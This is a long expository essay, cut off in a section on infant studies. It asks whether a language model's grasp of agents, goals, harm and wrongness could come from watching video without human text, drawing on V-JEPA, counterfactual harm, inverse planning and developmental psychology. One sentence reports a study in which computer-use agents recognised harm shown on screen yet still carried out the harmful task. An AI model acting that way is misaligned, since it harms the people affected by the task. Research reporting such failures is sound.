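# How much of a language model's grasp of agents, goals and harm comes from human text

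## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting text that people have written. In the process they learn to handle a good deal of ordinary knowledge about people, such as who wants what, who is mistaken and what hurts. When asked whether it is harmful to push a small child off a high wall, a model will answer that it is, usually with reasons. Whether a learner could get as far without any human writing is a question for developmental psychology, philosophy and machine learning.

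To learn that pushing a child off a wall is dangerous, a learner that could only watch would need to see a child on a high wall get pushed, fall and cry. It would also need to see enough children sit on walls without being pushed to know that they don't usually fall. A language model trained only on text has instead had sentences written by people. Some describe events and leave the reader to draw the conclusion, such as "Tom shoved his sister and she needed stitches." Others state the conclusion, such as "Pushing is dangerous, and one must not do it."

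*Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), a paper on moral reasoning in language models, includes a worked answer to this question: if someone pushes a man into a wall during a house demolition, is this clearly wrong by ordinary American standards as of 2020? The answer is that he may get hurt, that a demolition site makes this more dangerous, and "so it is wrong". This moves from a prediction that he may get hurt to a moral judgment about the push. One could in principle learn to make the prediction by watching people hit walls, but it is much less clear what one would watch to learn the moral judgment. The question as posed also asks only what Americans think.

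### How the two kinds of model learn

To train a language model, engineers split a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. After "he pushed her off the wall and she", the word "fell" should get a high probability and "evaporated" a low one. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure uses only text, but people mostly describe falls the way they happen, so a model that captures the regularities of the text also indirectly captures many regularities of the world. Developers then train the model further on answers that people have written or preferred, which adds more human judgement.

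A video model can learn with no sentences at all. The method is self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts hidden parts of its own input, so that nobody has to supply the right answer. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) set out how this works in V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta. The program takes a clip of sixteen frames, about three seconds, and blanks out large blocks of the picture for the whole length of the clip. A neural network called the encoder turns what remains visible into lists of numbers, or representations. A second network, the predictor, has to work out from these what representations the hidden parts would have had. Training shrinks the gap

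‖ p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part) ‖₁

where f is the encoder, p the predictor, f̄ a copy of the encoder whose weights trail behind the original's, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The trailing copy guards against a useless solution in which every clip gets the same numbers.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), who scaled up the method of predicting representations to more than a million hours of video in *V-JEPA 2*, point out that a model that must reproduce pixels has to place every leaf on a tree. A model that predicts representations can ignore the leaves and still predict the path of a moving object. A model that predicts how filmed scenes change is called a video world model. *Orca* (2026) lists V-JEPA 2.1 and LeWorldModel among this year's additions.

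The V-JEPA encoders learn without captions (*V-JEPA-LM*, 2026). To get answers in words, engineers joined them to a language model, using 88.5 million captions and question–answer pairs for V-JEPA 2 and 72.5 million for V-JEPA 2.1. The combined system's answers therefore don't cleanly measure what the encoder learned from watching video. Multimodal language models, which accept video as well as text, are even further from learning from video alone. Those that Garrido and colleagues tested first learn to predict text and are trained on video only afterwards.

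### Testimony, agents, goals and harm

*Testimony* is what a learner takes from other people's statements instead of from its own observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts factual testimony with moral testimony. Nobody disputes that a friend's word can justify believing that a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that it can justify believing that eating the truck's beef is morally wrong. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, pessimists think there is something wrong with accepting moral conclusions on someone's word, while optimists think moral testimony is no worse than ordinary testimony.

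Some philosophers in that debate require a hearer to have grounds for trust that do not themselves rest on testimony. Critics reply that checking Alice against Bill and Bill against Carly may only lead back to Alice. A person can avoid this circle by going to look at the truck. A text-only model can compare text only with more text, though it can compare an enormous amount. It can also combine statements into conclusions that nobody wrote down, though these still rest on testimony.

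*Raw sensory data* means images, video or sound without captions, labels or other human descriptions. Narration on a soundtrack is a human description, so it does not count as raw. V-JEPA takes in only video frames. An *agent* is something that moves itself and acts to achieve goals, and a *goal* is the outcome an action is aimed at. Attributing a goal means treating an action as aimed at an outcome and predicting later actions from that aim.

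*Harm* is an event that leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account, and Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) put it into mathematics in *Counterfactual harm*. Their example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 patients in a hundred and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 recover anyway. Another cures 80 and kills 20. Eighty patients live either way, so the survival figures cannot tell the treatments apart. Yet the second kills ten people who would have lived if the doctor had stayed at home, and the first kills nobody. Richens and colleagues measure the harm as the expected value of

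max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}

where U is how well off the patient is and the default is what would have happened under some standard alternative, such as no treatment. The result is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

That formula poses two difficulties for a learner that only watches. First, no one ever observes the same patient both treated and untreated, so outcome statistics alone do not determine the number, and the learner also needs a model of what causes what. Second, the formula takes U as given. A film of the child on the wall shows the fall and the crying, but nothing in it marks this as worse than sitting there. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) sets out rival definitions, some of which require the event to cause a state that is itself bad for the person, or to compare badly with one particular alternative. The child on the wall is harmed under all of these definitions.

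Finally, a *value concept* is a representation of what is good, bad, harmful or wrong. A model can have one without acting on it. *SEAM* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, found that they refused a harmful task when someone stated the harm, but carried out the same task when the evidence appeared only on the screen. The agents had reached the page with the decisive fact and recognised the harm, but this did not reliably stop them.

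### Five abilities and where they might come from

The answer about the wall draws on several abilities, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. *Detecting an agent* means telling the girl, who moved her own arm, apart from the boy, who is only falling under gravity. *Inferring her goal* means working out whether she put her arm out to shove him, to reach a ball or to catch hold of him, and using that to predict what she will do if he clings to the edge. *Attributing a belief* means taking into account what she thinks is true, which might be that there is deep snow below. Psychologists test this with false-belief tasks, which ask for a prediction about someone who is mistaken about the facts. *Recognising harm* means noticing that the boy is worse off, and *judging the harm wrong* means concluding that she should not have done what she did.

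These do not always occur together. A falling branch can harm someone without being an agent, and a dentist can hurt people without doing wrong. A shove that misses harms nobody but may still be wrong, and even quite young children can see it that way. Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin (2018), in *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, showed 195 three- and four-year-olds a puppet show in which characters tried to help or hinder another and either succeeded or failed. The children called the better-intentioned puppets nicer and gave punishment to the worse-intentioned ones, whatever the outcome. Many earlier studies had found that preschoolers judge by outcomes at first. A test that showed only successful hindering could not have determined whether the children were judging intentions or outcomes.

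Any of the five abilities might come from structure present before learning, from first-hand observation or from testimony, and most real cases will be mixtures. In animals, the prior structure comes from evolution. According to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, infants have a few such systems, including one for agents. In machines, the prior structure is the architecture. Engineers can build human conclusions into it, for example by hand-coding a program to divide scenes into objects, so even an untaught machine can contain human ideas.

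Observation and testimony are hard to separate in anyone who can talk. Larry Nucci's *Social Domain Theory* quotes an interview with a four-year-old girl who had just seen a boy hit another at preschool. She said that hitting hard would be wrong even without a rule, because the other boy could get hurt and cry, but that being noisy would be fine without one. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* reports that interview studies reliably find this distinction in children her age. Nucci follows the psychologist Elliot Turiel in thinking that children build the moral category from their experience of the harm itself, whereas rules about noise come from the social group. That may well be right, but the girl also reported a rule against hitting hard, so adults had told her it was wrong too, and we cannot tell from the interview how much of her reason came from them.

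David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) argues that observation is never enough to judge an act wrong. Someone who examines a wilful murder finds motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. A sapling that overtops and kills its parent oak has the same relation to it as a child who kills a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. A learner able to infer goals would see a difference, because the sapling wants nothing. Hume anticipated this objection and answered that a will is only another cause of the same relations. His answer is less convincing for a learner that sorts events by their causes, but recognizing that a murder was intended is still not the same as condemning it. Hume traced the condemnation to a feeling that arises from the constitution of our nature, meaning structure present before learning. If he was right, a learner that observes but never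 condemns may lack that feeling rather than exposure to human text.

### Three ways of measuring

Infants and video models cannot explain themselves, so researchers infer what they represent from indirect signs.

*Violation of expectation* compares surprise at possible and impossible events. For example, two films show a ball rolling behind a screen, and they match except that in one the ball never comes out. Infants show surprise by looking longer. For V-JEPA, Garrido and colleagues measure the gap between the representation the model predicts for the coming frames and the one it computes when they arrive. They count the film with the larger gap as the one the model treats as impossible. Untrained networks are an essential control and should pick the impossible film half the time. They came close to that on most of the tests, but scored 58 per cent on one set of films about support, because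 the films differed in ways unrelated to physics.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to find out what information it contains. For instance, they might record the activity while the model processes clips with and without a push, fit a single weighted sum that separates the two, and test it on new clips. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says that a successful probe lets researchers conclude that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, they have to alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. A flexible enough probe may also learn the distinction itself instead of reading it from the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends the usual safeguard, which is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and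 see how well it does. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

*Representational similarity* is how closely two systems agree on which items are alike. If people judge a shove to be more like a trip than like a hug, and the distances inside a model fall in the same order, the two agree on those three items. The usual calculation lists the distances between all pairs of items in each system and correlates the lists, so the systems don't need to share units. The resulting score is close to meaningless without controls. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) tested the measure on the acoustic layout of vowels, where the right answer is known. Trained speech and audio models scored 0.90 out of 1. The same sort of architecture with random weights, which has only the structure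 present before learning, scored 0.50, and plain spectral measurements of the sound, which involve no learning, scored 0.85. Changing which vowels were compared moved the gap between two systems by 0.146 on average, more than the 0.0545 gap of interest.

### How human conclusions get into raw data

Calling a model self-supervised settles less than one might hope, because people's conclusions can reach a video model, or the study of it, by several routes. In order of how much they convey to the model:

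1. Captions. "Boy shoves little girl off wall" supplies the agent, the act, the victim and, in the choice of "shoves", a hint of the verdict.
2. Labels used in training. "Pushing" is one word from a list that somebody drew up, and the model has to learn to divide clips along that list's lines.
3. Similarity judgements used in training. People mark which clips are alike without saying why, so the model receives their groupings but no names.
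4. The choice of what to film and keep. This conveys nothing about any single clip, but it decides what is common, what is rare and what never appears.
5. Labels used to train a probe. None of this reaches the model if its weights stay fixed. The labels show the researcher where to look.

The order is based on argument, not measurement, and the middle of it could change, because a large set of similarity judgements might well carry more information than a short list of crude labels. It also matters whether the judgements are used during training or after it. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses people's similarity judgements only to evaluate finished models, so the models learn no more from them than from probe labels.

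A video model's performance depends partly on which film it is trained on. Assran and colleagues selected scenes from well over a million hours of YouTube video by their resemblance to existing collections of human activities, which raised average accuracy by 1.4 points over the unfiltered pool. They also drew a quarter of their training samples from ImageNet, a set of photographs that people had gathered by category. Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on one collection at a time and tested its grasp of physical events. It performed near chance after training on short clips of people handling objects, but scored more than 70 per cent on every property tested after as little as 128 hours of tutorial videos. The short clips total about 168 hours, so quantity does not explain the difference.

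Probe labels, the last item on the list, determine what a result is called. V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3 per cent on a test of motion recognition. To get that score, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a probe, more elaborate than a weighted sum, on labelled clips. The encoder had already learned to keep the motions distinct without labels, but people supplied the list of motions and the labels used to train the probe.

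## What watching behaviour can reveal in principle about goals and harm

An infant or a video model may fail a test because it hasn't watched enough. But some limits would apply even to a learner with unlimited video and computing power, because agents with different goals can behave identically.

### Working backwards from an action to a goal

A woman walking down the street pauses, turns and starts running in the opposite direction. An onlooker might guess that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just posted a letter and is hurrying to her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from this example and propose that people reach such guesses by running a theory of planning in reverse. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning takes each goal the woman might have and asks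 how likely she would be to act like this if she had it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then combines the answer with how plausible the goal was to begin with:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To fill in the middle term, an observer needs a theory of how agents choose. Baker and colleagues assume that agents tend to reach their goals at the lowest cost. In their mazes, a straight step costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and costs stop when the agent reaches its goal. The agent can also make mistakes, so its probability of taking an action is proportional to exp(β × value). At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β rises it picks the best option more reliably. Liu and Spelke (2016), who tested infants for the same idea, call weighing rewards against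 costs a long-standing principle of intuitive psychology.

Suppose an agent can take either an apple or a banana. If it prefers apples, an apple is worth 1 to it and a banana 0, after subtracting the effort of getting them. If it prefers bananas, the numbers are the other way round. With β at 1, an apple-lover takes the apple with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73, and a banana-lover takes it with probability 0.27. An observer who starts with even odds and sees the agent take an apple now believes that it prefers apples with probability

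(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

A second apple raises this to 0.88 and a third to 0.95.

Effort changes how much a choice reveals. If the apple is up a ladder, the climb reduces the agent's gain from it by 1. The apple-lover then gains equally from either fruit and takes the apple half the time, while the banana-lover takes it 12 per cent of the time. Seeing the agent take one apple therefore raises the probability that it is an apple-lover to 0.81. If the banana is up the ladder instead, the same observation raises the probability only to 0.64, since the agent may just have wanted to avoid the climb.

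To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers films of a small circle moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They stopped each film at various points and asked where the circle was heading. In some films the circle went round a wall that had a gap in it, and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. The volunteers still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a circle heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. The best inverse planning model, which allows an agent to change its goal occasionally, correlated with the volunteers' ratings at 0.97.

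That is a close match, but a crude rule based only on the circle's most recent step reached 0.96. The rule went wrong mainly in films like the one just described. The experimenters had also told the volunteers that the circles were intelligent aliens, that each was moving towards a goal and that none could pass through walls. So the study is good evidence that people can draw the inference once they have these assumptions, but it does not show where people get them in ordinary life.

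### An agent that takes what it likes least

The fruit example takes for granted that the agent tries to get what it likes. Now imagine a perverse agent, which systematically favours what it likes least. A perverse banana-lover takes the apple 73 per cent of the time, exactly like an ordinary apple-lover. If the observer thinks all four combinations equally likely at the start, the beliefs develop like this:

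| Agent | Chance of taking the apple | Belief at the start | After one apple | After two apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, prefers apples | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary, prefers bananas | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Perverse, prefers apples | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Perverse, prefers bananas | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The observer soon rules out half the possibilities. But however many apples the agent takes, the probabilities in the two rows where it prefers apples always add up to 0.50.

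Hardly anyone would give perversity even odds. Suppose the observer gives it one chance in a hundred. The observer's confidence that the agent prefers apples now rises with each apple, but it can never exceed 0.99, which is how confident the observer was at the start that the agent was not perverse.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which measures how much each action in each situation is worth to them, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. More watching cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the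 observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, does not rule out absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and by that measure several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they are doing. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart that reverses both the wants and the planner, and its program needs little more than a couple of extra minus signs.

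They prove that the absurd explanations are simple, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is much more complicated. They support this by pointing to how intricate human biases are and how long people have failed to write them down. One can object that absurd explanations of this type exist for everything. A "law of nature" that just listed every event in order would fit the whole history of the universe, but physicists still look for simple laws, because real laws may well be the shortest way to generate that history. In the same way, a person's real wants and biases may be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. This seems to me a fair objection to the explanations in which the person wants nothing, or only wants to do what they do. It doesn't apply to the mirror-image explanation, which is practically as short as the original.

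An observer will expect the same next move in any surroundings whether they take the agent for a perverse banana-lover or an ordinary apple-lover. They can therefore still attribute goals, in the sense of predicting later actions from an aim. But they cannot work out which fruit would please the agent, which they would need to know to help it or to tell whether an event has harmed it.

### Older ambiguities, and how far modest assumptions go

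Computer scientists already knew of milder ambiguities. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, for instance so that a machine can learn from an expert driver. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they thought a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a list of what the expert does in each situation. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Doubling all the rewards of an agent that always takes the best option changes none of its choices. If an agent makes mistakes, an observer cannot tell strong preferences and a low β from weak preferences and a high β.

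Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the freedom that remains for agents that choose by the exponential rule, even with β fixed. Pick any number h for each situation, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + h(s) − γ E[h(s′)]

Here s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, γ the discount on later rewards, and E an average over what might come next. The agent's behaviour stays the same, as if every room held a gift and the agent had to pay its full value before entering. Economists can remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. But that assumes how good the action is, which a record of choices does not show.

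Observing an agent in more varied surroundings helps with some of this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that, if the surroundings differ enough, what the observer learns carries over to new surroundings even though the rewards are not fully determined. But a perverse agent is perverse everywhere, so new surroundings will not expose it. To rule out perversity, the observer has to assume something about the agent.

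The assumption can be quite modest. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that estimates an agent's preferences and its β together from a handful of short episodes. The program can infer that an agent dithers or wanders, but not that it is perverse, because it allows only positive values of β. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer the rest. They also point out that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions, which they cannot have got from observation and simplicity alone. Evolution, rather than testimony, could have supplied these assumptions, just as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied them to their program.

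Even an agent that isn't perverse can make systematic mistakes. If it prefers bananas but doesn't know there is one behind the screen, it may take the apple three times, and the observer will be 95 per cent sure, wrongly, that it prefers apples. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem in their mazes by assuming that the agent can see everything. Without that assumption, the observer has to infer beliefs as well as goals. Biases are even harder to allow for. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An observer who took the offers at face value would conclude that a person's social security number affects how much they like chocolate.

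### What it takes to measure harm

Inverse planning can also reveal what agents want for one another. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) uses it to infer whether one agent is helping or hindering another that is trying to get up a hill or open a box. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines inverse planning with a simulation of physical forces in a model named SIMPLE. But knowing whether an agent means to help or hinder doesn't settle whether it causes harm, since it can fail to hinder or do damage while trying to help.

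To find the harm done in a particular case, Richens and colleagues apply their formula to the outcome that actually occurred. If action a led to outcome y, the harm relative to the default action is

h(a, y) = Σ P(the default would have led to y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have led to, and U is again how well off the person is.

Suppose a girl pushes a boy off a wall and he breaks his arm. Let an unhurt arm be worth 1 to him and a broken one 0, and let the default be that she doesn't push. He was already wobbling, so there is a 10% chance that he would have fallen and broken his arm anyway. The harm is 0.9 × (1 − 0) + 0.1 × (0 − 0) = 0.9. If he had been certain to break it anyway, the harm would have been 0.

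The film shows the broken arm but not the one chance in ten, though an observer who has seen many other boys wobble on walls, and has a good model of what makes them fall, could estimate it. Statistics alone can leave a wide range of possible values for harm. In the earlier example of two treatments, one kills 20 patients in a hundred because they are allergic to it, while half of all patients are robust enough to recover unaided. Richens and colleagues get a harm of 0.1 for this treatment by assuming that the allergy is unrelated to robustness. The harm would be zero if only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, and 0.2 if only robust patients had it, but the survival figures would be the same in all three cases. When the causes are unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the highest harm that the figures allow, which here is 0.2. They also note that in a simulation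 one can measure directly what would have happened. A sufficiently accurate video world model might therefore be able to replay the scene on the wall without the push.

The default raises a different problem. In another of their examples, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs he would have liked. If she has no obligation to, the natural default is that she keeps them, and she does him no harm. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for them, the default is that she hands them over, and the harm is 1. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and treat it as part of the question someone is asking. A learner could watch Bob pay, but it would also need to understand that paying for something entitles you to it.

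Sometimes even the complete causal structure doesn't determine whether someone was harmed. In one case, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two causal diagrams are identical apart from the labels, yet intuitively Alice harms Bob in the robbery and not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues therefore compare the robbery with a world in which neither woman robs Bob, but the shooting with one in which Eve tortures him. The relevant difference seems to be that Alice fired to prevent the torture. If so, an observer who can infer goals has some evidence about which comparison to make.

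That leaves U. If we assume that the boy isn't perverse, his behaviour can show that he would rather not break his arm. But people don't always want what is good for them, and a boy who wants to sit on a high wall may be an example. His choices also don't show how his gains and losses compare with anyone else's. Doubling all his rewards wouldn't change predictions of what he will do, but it could change whether his broken arm counts as worse than the girl's losing her ball. An observer must also decide who or what can be well or badly off. One could describe a ball rolling downhill as having the goal of reaching the bottom, and then count a wall in its path as a harm to the ball. Crying and flinching are evidence of harm only to a learner that already treats them as signs of something bad, perhaps because it has felt pain itself.

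Changing the definition of harm does not remove this requirement. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* also takes the utilities of outcomes as given, and it adds a default utility below which an outcome counts as bad.

### From harm to wrongness

A learner that could calculate the harm correctly would still not know whether the girl did wrong. If the treatment that kills 20 patients in a hundred is the only one available, a doctor may be right to give it despite the harm, because more patients survive with it than without it. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, a passer-by with no duty of care who leaves a patient to die does no harm, but they accept that this may still be morally reprehensible.

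Somebody also has to decide how much harm should count against benefit. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the chosen weight. They tried this on trial data for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day when they ignored harm and 17.3 mg when they set λ to 100. Further trials could make the estimates of both doses more precise, but they could not show which value of λ is right.

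Many philosophers think that moral conclusions in general cannot be drawn from observation alone. On the usual reading of Hume, one cannot derive what ought to be from statements about what is. "She pushed him and his arm broke" does not imply "she ought not to have pushed him" unless one adds a premise such as "one ought not to break people's arms". G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that, whatever natural property someone identifies with goodness, we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem. Both involve conclusions that require a premise beyond what is observed, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what a person wants, and one could know what everyone wants without knowing what is right.

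Moral naturalists reply that wrongness is itself a natural property, perhaps one involving people's well-being or what allows them to live together. We can sensibly ask whether an act with this property is wrong, but that shows only that "wrong" and a description of the property differ in meaning. People could also sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before they discovered that it was. If the naturalists are right, a learner that only watched might in principle discover the property that people call wrongness. It would still need some reason to sort events by that property instead of by one of countless others.

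A learner might find out which acts people condemn by watching how others react to them, whether or not the naturalists are right about what makes those acts wrong. When a child pushes another off a wall, adults who see it frown, pull the pusher away and comfort the victim. These reactions aren't statements, so a learner that picked up on them would not be relying on testimony, but it would still be learning from human verdicts.

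## Experiments with infants who cannot yet speak

An observer can't infer what agents want from what they do without first assuming something about agents, for instance that they don't systematically pursue what they like least. Psychologists have tested whether infants who understand little or no speech make such assumptions. By three months, infants seem to expect agents to reach their goals without wasted effort. It is much less certain that infants prefer agents who help others to agents who hinder them, because a large study failed to replicate the best-known evidence for this.

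### Two systems for understanding people

Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, lists six systems of core knowledge, which deal with places, objects, number, geometry, agents and social beings. They work automatically and unconsciously and pick out abstract properties. The object system, for example, treats a car and a grape alike, as solid bodies that move along continuous paths. Spelke argues that the systems stay the same throughout life and that they are ancient, since other animals show the same abilities with the same limits. She counts a system as innate if it already works when an infant first gets usable information about the things it applies to.

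Two of the six systems concern people. The agent system represents beings that move themselves and take efficient routes to their goals, and it applies as readily to a hen or a cartoon ball as to a person. The social system represents individuals who share attention and feelings and form lasting bonds. It responds to cues such as imitation and comforting. For instance, four-month-olds look longer at a character who has copied somebody than at one who responded with a different action.

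On this account, neither system alone can represent helping. To see that one puppet is helping another, an infant must see an action both as aimed at a goal and as done for somebody, and a different system represents each of these. The same would be true of seeing that a girl shoved a boy to hurt him.

### Goals, and what they are worth to an agent

Most later work on infants and goals builds on a study Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left with a ball on the right, until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys. In some trials the hand reached left again and took the ball, and in others it reached right and took the bear. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached to the same side as before, for the other toy. Five-month-olds did the same, though more weakly. Nine-month-olds did not show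 this pattern when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toys instead. They had apparently kept track of the hand's goal, and they did not treat the rod as having one.

An infant might still pass this test by learning that the hand goes with the bear, without any idea of a goal. A test published in 1995 by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues is harder to pass that way. They showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. Then they removed the barrier, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had been watching that movement all along. Other infants had first seen the same jumps with the barrier out of the way, so the jumps had never served a purpose. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test.

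Infants may have a simple rule that agents go round obstacles and otherwise move in straight lines, or they may have a sense of how much effort an action takes. Liu's *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* describes how she and Spelke separated these possibilities with six-month-olds. The infants watched a cartoon character leap over tall barriers to reach its goal. When the barrier was then replaced with a low one, they looked longer if the character leapt far higher than it needed to than if it made a low jump. When the barrier was never in the way, they showed no systematic preference, so they were not just attracted to high jumps. In a third experiment, the character first jumped with the barrier off to one side, and then the barrier blocked its path. The infants again looked longer at the needlessly high leap, although they had never seen this character clear an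 obstacle.

Inverse planning also requires an estimate of reward, which an observer can infer from how much effort an agent will make to reach a goal. Liu, Spelke and two colleagues tested this in 2017 with ten-month-olds. A character jumped a low barrier to reach a yellow figure but refused to jump a medium one. To reach a blue figure, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The character approached and refused both figures, and only the size of the barriers differed. Then both figures appeared without barriers. The infants looked longer when the character went to the yellow figure, as though they had expected it to choose the blue one, which it had worked harder to reach.

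The experimenters found the same with steeper ramps and wider gaps. Each version equalised some simple feature that could have explained the result, such as the speed or length of the path. Liu also compared several computer models of what infants might be doing. In one, the value of a goal to an agent was just how often the agent chose it. In another, distance travelled was used in place of physical effort. Only a model that weighed physical effort against value in a single sum could account for all these results as well as Woodward's and Gergely's.

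Looking times of this sort show what infants predict, but not whether they think that the blue figure pleases the character. An observer who believed that the character works hardest for what it likes least would make the same prediction. However, Amy Skerry and Spelke reported in 2014 that infants who don't yet talk notice when an agent's emotional reaction doesn't fit the outcome of its attempt. If so, infants connect reaching a goal with being pleased and missing it with being upset. They would then have at least a rough way to judge how well off a victim is, which Richens and colleagues leave open in their formula for harm.

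### Learning by doing, or by watching

Jean Piaget, who founded much of developmental psychology, held that infants build their knowledge of the world out of their own actions. On that view, they would understand another person's reach only after reaching for things themselves. This fits the finding that infants learn to grasp objects at about the age when they begin to pass Woodward's test.

Three-month-olds cannot yet pick things up, so in 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave them the experience early with Velcro-covered mittens, which made toys stick to their hands when they batted at them. After two or three minutes of this, the infants treated another person's mittened hand as reaching for a particular toy and not just for a place. Skerry, Susan Carey and Spelke later found that mitten training also led three-month-olds to expect people to take account of barriers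 when reaching. Sarah Gerson and Woodward compared infants who wore the mittens with infants who only watched someone else use them, and found the benefit only in those who had worn them, which suggests that any learner that can only watch is at a disadvantage.

But the infants' learning was oddly narrow. According to Liu, infants with mitten training understand the actions of a hand in a similar mitten, but not those of a bare hand. The benefit also disappears if the test uses different toys from the training. If the infants had learned the idea of a goal, they should have been able to apply it to bare hands and new toys. Liu suggests that three-month-olds already see people as acting for goals, but that something about reaching puzzles them. Infants who have never grasped anything may not understand why a toy moves with the hand that touches it. The mittens would then teach them that touching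 these toys has this effect.

If she is right, a simpler event should help as much as the training. Liu and her colleagues tested 152 three-month-olds in five experiments without mittens. In the main one, a person reached over a barrier and touched an object, which lit up at once. When the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer at the old curved reach than at a direct one. In a control experiment, the hand stopped just short of the object, which lit up half a second later. These infants looked equally long at both reaches, so the light alone was not enough to produce the effect. The team repeated the main result in a further experiment, with the analysis registered in advance.

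These infants had never reached for anything, so they cannot have learned to understand reaching by reaching. But they had kicked, sucked and turned their heads, and had watched people for three months, so the experiment doesn't settle whether infants are born expecting efficient action or quickly learn to expect it. Newborns and newly hatched chicks are better subjects for that question. The three-month-olds are very unlikely to have got this expectation from testimony, because they couldn't follow an explanation of efficient reaching. The decisive cue, an object that changes at the moment of contact, is just as visible on film.

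Spelke notes that three-month-olds do not know which goals people are likely to have. Unlike older infants, they do not assume that a person who reaches is reaching for an object rather than toward a place. But they quickly learn a particular person's goal when they see suitable evidence.

### Does it take language to see one agent acting on another?

Spelke thinks that the agent system and the system for social beings compete for attention, so a young infant can see a movement as aimed at an object or as a social gesture, but not as both. She points out that nine-month-olds smile at people who copy their pointless gestures, but not at people who copy what they do with objects. Infants under ten months accept objects from anybody and show no understanding of giving. In an experiment she ran with Jonathan Beier, infants saw two people turn to face each other as they talked. Ten-month-olds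 expected the two to keep facing each other after they had changed places. Younger infants were no more surprised when a person turned away from a friendly greeting than when the person turned towards it.

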